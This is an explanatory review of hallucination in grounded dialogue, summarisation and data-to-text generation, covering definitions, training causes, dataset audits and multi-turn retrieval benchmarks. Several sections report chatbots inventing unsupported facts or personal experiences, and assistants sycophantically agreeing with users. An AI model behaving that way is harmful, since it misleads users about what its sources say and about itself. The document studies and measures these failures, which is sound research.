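# Hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue, summarisation and data-to-text generation

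## What counts as hallucination when a model is given a source?

In natural language generation, a hallucination is content in a program's output that its source does not support. The source is the material the program has to rely on, such as an article, a set of retrieved passages or a table. Large language models hallucinate even when the source is short and included with the request. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, and researchers later extended it to other tasks (Liu, Gangal et al., *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025).

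The three tasks differ in their inputs and in the purpose of their outputs. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a chatbot receives the conversation so far, together with a document or retrieved passages, and writes a reply meant to inform the user while keeping up the conversation. In summarisation, a model receives a text, such as a news article, and writes a shorter one that preserves the main content. In data-to-text generation, a model turns structured data (a table, a database record, a series of measurements) into prose for people who would rather not read the data itself. For example, it might write a match report from a table of scores.

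### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

Faithfulness means that the output agrees with the source, and factuality means that it agrees with the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* and divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues make explicit in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) that paraphrases, and anything a reader could infer from the source, do not count as hallucinations.

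The labels have shifted a little since that earlier paper, in which Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misused terms found in the article, and an extrinsic one brought in terms from outside. One of their systems called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when summarising an article about candidates for that office. The error was intrinsic because the terms came from the article, even though the researchers objected only that the article did not confirm the description. Under the 2022 definition, it looks more like an addition.

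An invented example shows how the categories work. A hotel database holds this record: Harbour Hotel; opened 2012; 40 rooms; price range moderate; WiFi blank. A matching document reads, "The Harbour Hotel opened in 2012. It has 40 rooms and moderate prices." Three systems produce the following outputs.

| Task | Output | Unsupported words | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text, from the record | "40 moderately priced rooms and no WiFi" | "no WiFi" | Addition |
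| Summarisation, of the document | "opened in 2010" | "2010" | Contradiction |
| Dialogue, from the document; the user has asked whether the hotel is any good | "I stayed there last year and loved it. It has 40 rooms." | "I stayed there last year and loved it" | Addition |

The summary is easier to judge than the data description, since 2010 and 2012 cannot both be the opening year. A blank WiFi field means only that nobody entered a value, so "no WiFi" adds a claim that the record doesn't show. If the database had a rule that blank means absent, "no WiFi" would be faithful. Anyone checking the output therefore needs to know the conventions of the data as well as its contents.

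The chatbot's second sentence is faithful. Its first has no support in the document, and it cannot be true, since a program does not stay in hotels. (People who score chatbots disagree about whether personal remarks and small talk should count as hallucination at all.)

### Why a true statement can be a hallucination

Even if the Harbour Hotel really has no WiFi, the description "no WiFi" is a hallucination, because the WiFi field in the hotel's record is blank and nothing else in the record supports the claim. The description is then true only by chance. A system that fills blank fields this way will also write "no WiFi" for the next hotel with a blank field, which may have WiFi.

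Maynez and colleagues found that a summary of the article on the London mayoral candidates mentioned the "2016" election. The year was correct and also appeared in the human-written summary, but it was nowhere in the article, so they counted it as an extrinsic hallucination in both summaries.

An answer that contradicts its source can also be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Conversely, if the 2012 in the hotel record is a typing error, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false.

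Researchers disagree about whether true additions do any harm. Maynez and colleagues defended them where they improve a summary, because a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game that no single match record contains. But more than 90% of the additions they found were wrong, which is the best argument for caution. Checking whether an addition is true also requires evidence from outside the source, so it is slower and more expensive than comparing two texts.

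### How much each task tolerates

Ji and colleagues compared the tasks by what serves as the source and how much hallucination people will accept. In summarisation, the source is the text to be shortened. In data-to-text generation it is non-linguistic data, and in dialogue it is the conversation so far, external knowledge sentences, or both. They rated tolerance for hallucination as very low in summarisation and data-to-text generation, where the output must be faithful to be useful. They rated it higher in dialogue because a chatbot should also be engaging, especially in open-domain conversation, which has no fixed topic or task.

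The rating for dialogue covers very different systems. One of the survey's dialogue examples comes from a task-oriented system, the kind that helps a user book something. Its source is a small record with a hotel's name and a moderate price range. An output that puts the hotel in a high price range is a contradiction, and one that places it in San Diego is an addition. This is essentially the same case as the Harbour Hotel data description, and it is hard to see why a person booking a room should tolerate an invented city just because the task is dialogue. The purpose of the particular system probably matters more than the label of its task. The "very low" rating for summarisation is also less settled than it appears, because Ji and colleagues report elsewhere in the survey that researchers have not agreed on whether true additions to a summary are desirable.

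### Definitions written since 2025

Chatbots often answer without being given a document, which makes it unclear what counts as the source. Several recent definitions address this, but they conflict.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark co-written by the lead author of the 2022 survey, keeps the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but changes their definitions. A hallucination is now intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support there, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. "No WiFi" therefore changes from extrinsic to intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the new definitions, so two papers that report rates of "extrinsic hallucination" may be counting different things.

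Bang and colleagues argue that factuality should be judged against an outside authority, and hallucination only against the evidence the model had. On their view, if a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics host, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. This distinction is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect training data, so their benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

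Liu and colleagues instead require the evaluator to first state a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates only if at least one claim is false. "Opened in 2010" is false against the document. "No WiFi" is unknown against the record, so whether it is a hallucination depends on the evaluator's rule for blank fields. The scheme is useful because evaluators have to write such rules down. But much of what summarisation researchers have counted as hallucination for years no longer counts unless the evaluator specifically rules it out.

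Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. By this definition, a wrong answer such as "it may have opened in 2010, but I am not sure" would not be a hallucination. In their audit of 91 papers from five major conferences, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define it more broadly to include anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding.

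When a model is given a source, researchers still mostly judge hallucination by whether the output is faithful to that source. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, including 31 on summarisation, nine on data-to-text generation and six on dialogue. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what the annotators had checked them against. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) also defines a faithfulness hallucination as output that contradicts, ignores or fabricates information relative to the input.

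### How training texts teach a model to add

One cause of additions is the training data. To build a system for a single task, developers traditionally collect pairs of a source *x* and a reference text *y* written by a person. Source-reference divergence occurs when *y* contains content that *x* does not. For example, the reference text for the Harbour Hotel record might be "The Harbour Hotel, near the station, has 40 moderately priced rooms." The record has no field for location, but the writer knew the town and added that the hotel was near the station.

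Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the reference text given the source. That probability breaks down token by token:

log p(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

The formula treats every token in the same way, so it rewards a high probability for "station" just as it does for "40", although only "40" came from the source. The model can learn to predict "40" by copying the number of rooms, a rule that works on any record. No such rule exists for "near the station". Unless the model memorises this one pair, it can raise the probability of those words only by learning that hotel descriptions tend to mention a location at this point. It will then tend to supply a location when a new record also lacks one.

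The objective also punishes restraint. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, start from the standard identity

KL(p_ref ‖ p) = −E[log p(*y* | *x*)] + E[log p_ref(*y* | *x*)]

where p_ref is the distribution of human reference texts, p is the model's distribution, E is an average over the reference texts, and KL measures how far the model is from the human writers. The first term on the right is the training loss. The second does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss means imitating the reference texts as closely as possible, unsupported content included. If 35 in 100 comparable reference texts mention a location that is missing from the record, the best-fitting model will do so about 35% of the time when it samples its output. A model that never did so would give those 35 texts a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite.

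Taking only the most probable output does not always prevent hallucination. Kang and Hashimoto fitted a single bell curve to data with a cluster of valid points around zero and a cluster of invalid points far to the right. The curve that minimised the loss peaked between the clusters, where there was hardly any data.

They then looked for the problem in Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the opening of a news article with its headline. Of 300 headlines sorted by hand, 35% contained facts missing from the text. One text announced that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and the headline said businesses could have it "Thursday". They point out that a model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability here must also invent days elsewhere. Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text, so a model can lower its loss considerably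 by learning to guess.

Ji and colleagues trace divergence to two causes. Sometimes it is an unintended result of cheap data collection. The WikiBio dataset pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the article, and according to a count they cite, 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box. In other cases divergence is inherent in the task, as in open-domain conversation, where a good human reply often adds new information.

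Ji and colleagues also cite evidence that models still hallucinate when their training pairs contain very little divergence. They attribute this to errors in how a model represents the source, and to decoding (the step that picks the words) that draws on the wrong part of the source. An error such as "opened in 2010" fits this explanation better than it fits divergence.

A general-purpose chatbot seldom learns one task from paired data, but its training can pose a similar problem. Developers fine-tune a base model on example answers, some of which contain facts the base model never absorbed. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 training examples and removed the claims that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, could not recall consistently when questioned. After the model was trained on the edited answers, 56.2% of the claims in its biographies of real people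 were supported, up from 36.0%. It also declined to answer for 252 of the 500 people, compared with four for the ordinary version, and the number of supported claims fell by about half. The experiment measured factuality without a source, so it is only analogous to the three tasks, where the training text can also contain something the model has no means of working out.

### When a prompted model draws on memory

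A user can also paste a record into a chatbot and ask for a description. Additions still appear, even though this task involves no reference texts. The usual explanation is parametric knowledge, which a model absorbs in training and stores in its weights rather than taking from the source. The Harbour Hotel does not exist, so the model has no specific information about it beyond the record. But its training data included many hotel descriptions, which are likely to mention WiFi. For a famous subject, parametric knowledge is more specific. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) warns that parametric knowledge of a well-known book can interfere with the text the model has to summarise.

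In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an answer comes from the source. They gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article with the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic. They then split each answer into single facts and used an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another) to check each fact against the supplied sentences. For most models in English, the share of the answer supported by the source levelled off at 70–75%. Two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, reached only about 55%.

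These figures need some care because the request did not forbid outside information, and a stricter prompt raised the supported share. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Tao and colleagues count everything unsupported as parametric knowledge, so they do not separate new inferences or wild guesses from remembered facts. A second experiment comes closer to showing that the models use memory. When they made the supplied sentences false by swapping names, the supported share fell for all six models, from 76% to 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

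It is less clear than it once seemed whether models follow the source or their memory when the two conflict. Ji and colleagues cited a finding that large models favour memory, but *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* refers to recent studies in which models tend to rely on the input text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that the result varies with the task. When models checked claims, a conflict often pushed them towards the supplied text, while on common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer, they relied more on memory. Augenstein's group also found that such conflicts are rare in passages retrieved by a search, and that experiments with artificial texts exaggerate their effect. If so, a model describing the Harbour Hotel is more likely to make an error about the blank WiFi field than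 about the opening date.

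## Why do chatbots trained on human conversation go beyond their documents?

Until about 2022, researchers usually built document-based chatbots by paying people to chat about a text and then training a model on the conversations. These conversations contain a lot of source-reference divergence, because people talk about themselves and add outside facts even with a document in front of them. Models trained on the conversations learned to do the same, and some went beyond their documents more often than the people had.

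### How researchers collected the conversations

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers for the 22,311 conversations in *Wizard of Wikipedia*. In each pair, one person played a curious apprentice and the other a knowledgeable wizard. Before each of the wizard's replies, a search program fetched Wikipedia passages totalling about 61 sentences, which only the wizard could see. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the reply, or on "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply. Wizards chose "no sentence used" only 6.2% of the time.

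Wizards added material of their own to the sentences they chose. They were told to avoid simply parroting the text and to make it fun and engaging where possible. The topics also encouraged personal talk, because Dinan and colleagues took them from statements such as "I recently got a cat", which workers had written for invented characters in an earlier dataset. In a conversation about lifeguards, one wizard wrote that they had always admired lifeguards and were not a strong swimmer, which no encyclopedia article could support.

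People seem to enjoy conversation that strays from the article. On topics that also appeared in the training data, raters gave human partners 4.13 out of 5, against 2.92 for a model that wrote its own replies from Wikipedia. The humans' word overlap with the topic's article was 11.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the model's was 30.0. But the model also sometimes wrote nonsense ("I love pressure-versed water"), so the ratings don't prove that people liked the straying.

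*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduced CMU-DoG, a dataset of 4,112 conversations about 30 films. The documents were Wikipedia extracts with basic facts, reviews and three key scenes. In about half the conversations, only one worker had the document and had to persuade the other to watch the film or avoid it. In the rest, both workers had the document, and their instructions were to imagine they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it.

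Workers with the document were not allowed to use personal knowledge that wasn't in it. This rule is hard to reconcile with the other instructions, since the document doesn't contain a worker's opinion of a film or an imagined evening at the cinema. One worker discussing *The Shape of Water* called Guillermo del Toro a favourite director and commented on the violence in all of his films. Zhou and colleagues classed 1,443 of the conversations as low quality because they shared so little wording with the document, but trained their models on the full set.

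*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 dataset of about 11,000 conversations. The paired workers had no fixed roles. Each had a reading set that could include a newspaper article, introductions from Wikipedia and fun facts from Reddit, and the two sets sometimes differed so that each person had something to tell the other. For every message, workers marked which part of the reading set they had used. They could also choose "Personal Knowledge", so the rules allowed them to go beyond the documents.

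A reply also has to respond to what the other person has just said. If someone asks, "Have you stayed at the Harbour Hotel?", the document about the hotel doesn't contain the answer, but a person can answer truthfully from memory. A model trained with such replies as reference texts learns to answer these questions with anecdotes.

One of Dinan and colleagues' models shows this directly, because it picked its replies from those in the training data instead of writing its own. In a chat about e-books, it told its human partner that it had a Kindle and had once had a Nook. The workers who originally wrote those sentences may have owned the devices.

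### The audit of human replies

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, measured how much of this material the three datasets contain. Two annotators with linguistics backgrounds judged 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset. They recorded whether the document snippet supported all, part or none of the reply, and used separate categories for vague replies and for faithful replies that did not fit the conversation. They also labelled what the speaker was doing, using six speech acts from a 1992 system for describing talk. The examples below are invented.

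| Speech act | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals opinions, feelings or experiences | "I loved my stay there." |
| Edification | Gives objective information | "It has 40 rooms." |
| Advisement | Suggests, advises or commands | "You should book early." |
| Confirmation | Agrees, disagrees or shares an idea | "I agree that it's good value." |
| Question | Asks for information or guidance | "When are you travelling?" |
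| Acknowledgement | Shows only that the message has arrived | "Yeah." |

These labels are separate from the judgement about support. "It has 40 rooms" and "It is near the station" are both edification, although the Harbour Hotel document supports only the first. A disclosure can also be faithful. One worker was unsure where dragons came from but knew that they featured in the myths of many cultures, a fact stated in the snippet. Dziri and colleagues counted a disclosure as a hallucination when the snippet did not support its opinion, feeling or experience. They applied the same rule to facts, including true ones.

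In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0% of the human replies contained unsupported content. The snippet supported part of the reply in 42.3% of cases and none of it in 19.7%. Only 24.1% of replies were both faithful and a good fit for the conversation. The share of replies with unsupported content was similar in CMU-DoG (66.5%) and Topical-Chat (63.9%), but most of those replies had no basis in the snippet.

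The two annotators agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.83 to 0.89 for support and 0.72 to 0.78 for speech acts.

Four crowdworkers then judged 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset with the shortest snippets, and found unsupported content in 74.4%. On a subset of 500 replies that three workers judged, kappa was 0.75 for support and 0.61 for speech acts. The gap between 62.0% and 74.4% is too large to be sampling error alone, so the crowdworkers were probably stricter than the experts. The first question on their form was whether the reply contained any unsupported information, including opinions and feelings, which may have made them look harder for it.

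Disclosure was the most common kind of unsupported content, making up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Edification was also common. Given a snippet about *The Social Network*, one worker mentioned that Justin Timberlake was in the film, which is true but not in the snippet. Other workers agreed with something their partner had said that the snippet did not support.

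Two features of the audit affect the rate for Wizard of Wikipedia in opposite directions. Dziri and colleagues left out replies for which the wizard had not chosen a sentence, which were the least likely to be faithful. But they compared each remaining reply only with its snippet, which averaged 27 words, although the wizard had seen dozens of other sentences. A fact taken from one of those sentences counted as unsupported even though it came from Wikipedia. This matters less for disclosures, since hardly any could have come from another passage.

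Whether a personal remark counts as a hallucination depends on who makes it. A worker who wrote "I love ice cream" was probably telling the truth, and the remark did no harm to the conversation. A chatbot cannot have eaten ice cream or stayed in a hotel, so the same kind of remark from a chatbot would be false. The high rates in the human data therefore mean that the conversations were poor reference texts for a system meant to rely on its documents, not that the workers were unreliable.

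### How models amplified the problem

Dziri and colleagues trained several models on each dataset, including GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, and DoHA, which handles the document and the conversation separately so that it can focus more closely on the document. The same two annotators judged 200 replies from each model. The table gives the share of replies with any unsupported content and, in brackets, the share with no support at all.

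| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% (19.7%) | 81.2% (66.0%) | 68.5% (39.6%) |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% (61.4%) | 81.5% (75.5%) | 72.5% (62.5%) |
| Topical-Chat | 63.9% (46.8%) | 79.0% (70.5%) | 78.0% (53.0%) |

Dziri and colleagues call this amplification. The evidence is strong for GPT-2, whose hallucination rate rose by at least 15 points on every dataset. They describe its 19.2-point rise on Wizard of Wikipedia as an increase in "full" hallucination, but according to their table that is the rise in the overall rate. The share of wholly unsupported replies rose much more, from 19.7% to 66.0%. People had often combined a fact from the snippet with a remark of their own, while GPT-2 tended to produce only the remark. For example, when asked what it thought about cinematography, it replied that it was studying the subject and had been doing photography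 for over 15 years.

The evidence that DoHA amplifies hallucination is weaker. With 200 replies in each sample, a gap of up to about nine points could be due to chance, and DoHA exceeded the human rate by more than that only on Topical-Chat. The human replies also came from the training data and the model replies from the test data, so they answered different messages. Another model, built to stay closer to the document, did not amplify hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia.

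Imitation alone cannot explain why chatbots hallucinate more often than the people in their training data, since a model that matched that data perfectly would hallucinate about as often as those people did. Dziri and colleagues suggest four further causes but leave testing them to later research.

- **Exposure bias.** During training, a model predicts each word from earlier words that a person wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words, so errors can build up. Once a reply has begun "I'm a", for example, the model is likely to continue with a job or a hobby. This would explain why a reply that starts with a personal remark never returns to the document.
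- **Likelihood training on noisy data.** This is the argument that Kang and Hashimoto had made about headlines. It accounts well for the copying of unsupported content. It is less clear why it should push the rate above the human one.
- **Sampling.** Dziri and colleagues suspected that the most probable reply is often the correct one, and that choosing words partly at random leads the model away from it. But their sampling method could also have amplified hallucination by being too predictable. It drew each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities added up to 60%. If "I" opened 60% of the training replies and the rest were spread over many other words, the model would open every reply with "I".
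- **Pretraining.** GPT-2 had learned from internet text before it saw any of these conversations, and it may have acquired biases there that later training did not remove. The audit offers no way to check this, because it did not include a version of the model without pretraining.

The same group soon tested the influence of the training data in *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022). Another model, T5, hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies after training on Wizard of Wikipedia, but in only 23.2% after training on a version in which workers had rewritten the unsupported replies. The data were therefore responsible for much of the problem, but not all of it, because only 5.6% of the rewritten replies were still unsupported, far below the model's 23.2%. When the T5 trained on the original data was tested on Wizard of Wikipedia's own conversations, its rate was 48.0%, lower than the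 human rate, so amplification evidently depends on the model.

### Do current assistants still talk about themselves?

Developers of current assistants teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and no longer train mainly on datasets like these. The audit's figures of 62.0% and 81.2% are therefore not estimates for present-day chatbots.

Assistants can still invent a personal life, mostly when the user invites it. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues held 960 simulated conversations with each of four assistants from 2024. Many of the opening messages asked for personal details, such as what the assistant had most enjoyed as a child. In one conversation about anxiety at parties, the assistant said it sometimes stepped outside for a few minutes to regroup. Human-like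 behaviour, including invented experiences like this, was most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how inviting a chatbot to share personal experiences leads it to invent them. When users described an experience of their own and asked for something similar in return, a reasoning model made up a past for itself on about 40% of turns, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. With a plain assistant prompt the rate was 22%, so role-play was not the only reason. The rate was close to zero in conversations that did not invite such stories. A single instruction not to claim a past reduced the rate of invention from 39% to 1%.

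Chen's model had no document to answer from. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied a setting closer to grounded dialogue, in which systems retrieved material before replying to people caring for relatives with dementia. The three models sometimes fabricated experience, but they used the first person much less than human carers did, even though the prompt encouraged them to write like fellow carers with experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human replies, 1.7% of those by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2% of those by GPT-4o-mini. Dziri and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-2.

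Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) reports only one case of a host claiming a personal experience, although the format seems to encourage such stories. The host said it had been so absorbed in a phone that it walked past a friend. The uploaded PDF was empty, so the hosts had no source material to discuss. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) lists a stranger case from outside such tools, in which Meta's assistant wrote of a nearly new air conditioner that it "never ended up using".

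These studies suggest that unsupported disclosure has become much rarer when the user only wants information from a document, but they don't provide a rate. Unlike the 2022 audit, none of them gave an assistant a snippet and had experts compare every reply with it.

### Agreeing with the user and adding from memory

Some workers in the audit went beyond the snippet by agreeing with their partner, and current assistants have a similar tendency, known as sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measured excessive agreement in five assistants given no earlier conversation. Rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini, with GPT-5.1 at 41%. The cause probably differs from that in the older chatbots. Developers train assistants on human approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

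A supplied document may offer some protection against sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) added to factual questions a claim supporting an answer that the model would otherwise have rejected. Models often switched to that answer whether or not the claim was the user's belief. When a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, the models agreed with the source more often. These results suggest that assistants' answers reflect whatever information they are given, and only partly a tendency to please the user.

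If the Harbour Hotel document gives the opening year as 2012 and the user insists on 2010, the assistant will probably keep to 2012. The risk of an unsupported answer is greater when the document doesn't cover the subject. If it doesn't mention WiFi, a user who writes, "It has free WiFi, doesn't it?" has supplied the only information about WiFi in the conversation, and an assistant that agrees has added a claim the document does not support.

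Additions from parametric knowledge are the other form that persists, and they predate instruction-tuned assistants. *A Unified Pre-training Framework for Conversational AI* (2021) describes a competition on Topical-Chat in which PLATO-2 competed both with and without the relevant facts for each turn. Crowdworkers assessed 100 samples, and the two versions tied for first place with a third system, so a large model could already satisfy human judges without its documents.

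Newer models store far more factual information, so their additions are more likely to be plausible facts than invented hobbies. The experiment by Tao and colleagues showed that unsupported content is still common when the prompt does not forbid outside knowledge. In the 2022 audit's terms, the problem has moved from disclosure towards edification, which is harder for users to notice. They can tell that a chatbot has never stayed at the Harbour Hotel without checking the document, but they have to read it to find out whether it mentions a nearby station.

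## How does a continuing conversation pull answers away from the documents?

Training on human conversations taught older chatbots to add material of their own. The conversation itself can also lead a chatbot away from its documents, whatever its training, because each reply depends on the turns before it. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system turns each new message into a search query and fetches a handful of passages. The model then reads the passages along with the earlier turns and writes a reply, which becomes part of the conversation it reads next time.

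Errors can occur at any of these steps. Suppose a booking site's chatbot answers from documents about many hotels, and a user has been asking it about the Harbour Hotel.

| User's message | What goes wrong | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it near the station?" | The search query does not name the hotel, so the passages describe a different one | "Yes, it's two minutes' walk away." |
| "Does it have WiFi?" | No document mentions WiFi at this hotel | "Yes, WiFi is free." |
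| "How much is a room?" | Prices vary by room and season, and the model assumes one case | "Rooms cost £90." |
| "So it's been open since 2010?" | An earlier reply gave the wrong year | "Yes, since 2010." |

### Questions that depend on earlier turns

A search for "Is it near the station?" can return passages about any hotel near a station. The model may recognise that they describe the wrong hotel. But search systems usually cut documents into short passages, and if a passage states only that "the hotel" is two minutes from the station, the model cannot identify the hotel.

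Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) measured in *MTRAG* how well search works in a long conversation. Their annotators wrote 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns, by chatting with a live RAG system about Wikipedia articles, financial forum posts, government web pages or technical documentation. After each question, they corrected the set of retrieved passages and then the reply, which needed repair in 92% of turns. Each turn, together with everything before it, became one of 842 test items, or "tasks".

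Recall at five is the share of the relevant passages that appear among a search program's first five results. For Elser, the best of the three programs in the study, it fell from 0.89 on the first turn to 0.47 on later turns.

Missing context explains only a small part of this drop. Later questions that made sense on their own scored 0.48, not much better than the 0.42 for questions that relied on earlier turns. Relevant passages were probably easier to find for the opening questions. Some of these questions came from existing question-answering datasets, and annotators wrote the others from documents the researchers had picked. For later turns, the annotators were told to ask questions that needed different passages.

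These figures already include the benefit of question rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's latest message into a question that makes sense on its own. For example, after a question about Apple's chief executive, "its address?" becomes "What is the address of Apple Inc?" Katsis and colleagues also tried searching with the whole conversation, but this often returned the same passages repeatedly. Rewriting raised Elser's overall recall only from 0.49 to 0.52, partly because fewer than a fifth of the later questions depended on earlier turns.

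The same group then wrote harder conversations. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, assembled 666 tasks, each from a different conversation, and favoured four kinds of difficult turn:

- unanswerable questions
- underspecified questions, which have several possible meanings
- questions that depend on earlier turns
- messages in which the user has not understood the last answer or disagrees with it

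Rewriting questions that depended on earlier turns raised Elser's recall at five from 0.39 to 0.52. For self-contained questions, recall rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. Even with rewriting, recall was only 0.32 for documents from banks and 0.39 for those from telecoms companies, against an average of 0.52 elsewhere. Rosenthal and colleagues partly attribute this to companies publishing very similar pages, such as those about credit cards. Retrieval would probably be just as difficult on a site covering hundreds of hotels.

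SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, based its 2026 Task 8 on this work. Teams could compete at finding passages, answering from passages known to be relevant, or both. According to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), replies in the second contest had to be based strictly on the documents provided.

The best retrieval systems all rewrote the question. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) reports that the winning team combined five rewrites of each question and scored 0.578, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the results. The runner-up, described in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), rewrote each message using the full conversation and scored 0.548.

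Meng and Ilvovsky's system came third of 38. In their development tests, rewriting with GPT-5.2 raised the retrieval score from 0.351 to 0.414. The system's failures still clustered in later turns, especially after the fifth. In 86% of the worst cases, none of the first ten results was relevant, so even a model that read all ten would have had no evidence for its answer.

A rewrite can also distort the question. If "How much is a room?" becomes "How much is a single room at the Harbour Hotel on a weekday?", the question has been narrowed to one meaning before the search begins. Meng and Ilvovsky suggest that a rewrite on its own can push the system towards the rewriter's interpretation. When they kept the user's own words alongside the rewrite, their combined score for answering rose slightly, from 0.581 to 0.592.

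### How models answer when the passages are right

To separate bad searches from bad answers, Katsis and colleagues tested nine language models in three conditions. In the first, the model received only the passages the annotators had marked as relevant, as if the search had been perfect. In the second, it received these passages plus enough other search results to bring the total to five. In the third, it received the first five results of a real search, relevant or not.

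On the 426 tasks that allowed a comparison, GPT-4o's overall score from a panel of LLM judges was 0.73 with a perfect search, 0.68 with extra passages and 0.66 with a real search. The human-written answers scored 0.94 in all three conditions. A perfect search would therefore close only about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4o and the human answers.

That gap may be overstated, because the judges compared every reply with the human answer, so the human answers were compared with themselves. The gap was smaller when three annotators rated replies to answerable questions from 1 to 4. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both scored 3.5 for faithfulness, and the human answers scored 3.8. Still, the models almost always did better on first turns than on later ones, even when they had the right passages, which suggests that they also have trouble interpreting a question in light of the conversation.

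The results were similar for the harder conversations and a newer set of 13 models. Given the right passages, the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.76 overall and 0.65 for faithfulness, against 0.96 and 0.85 for the human-written target answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 0.47 for faithfulness. But these scores also reflect the decision whether to answer, because a reply gets zero if it attempts an unanswerable question or says "I don't know" when the passages contain the answer.

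Replies can also resemble a good answer without being based on the passages. Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, report that their system scored 0.65 when judges compared its replies with human answers, but only 0.27 for faithfulness. Meng and Ilvovsky's system scored higher for faithfulness (0.73) than in the comparison with human answers (0.60). The model in the first system may have answered partly from parametric knowledge. Another possible explanation is that this system searched for short passages but gave the model the longer text around them, which the faithfulness judge may not have seen.

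### When the documents hold no answer

A user who asks whether the Harbour Hotel has WiFi expects a reply about WiFi. If no document mentions it, the faithful reply is that the documents don't contain the answer. Katsis and colleagues told their models to say when they could not find an answer, but the models still scored much lower on unanswerable questions. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model did poorly on these, though better than models from other families. Two smaller Llama models did better than the largest one, but only because they said "I don't know" too often in general.

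Some newer models are much better at declining to answer when the passages don't contain the answer. In the tests by Rosenthal and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-OSS models frequently did so. The instruction about missing answers was the same as in the earlier study, so the improvement probably comes from the models. Most of the 13 models tested still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

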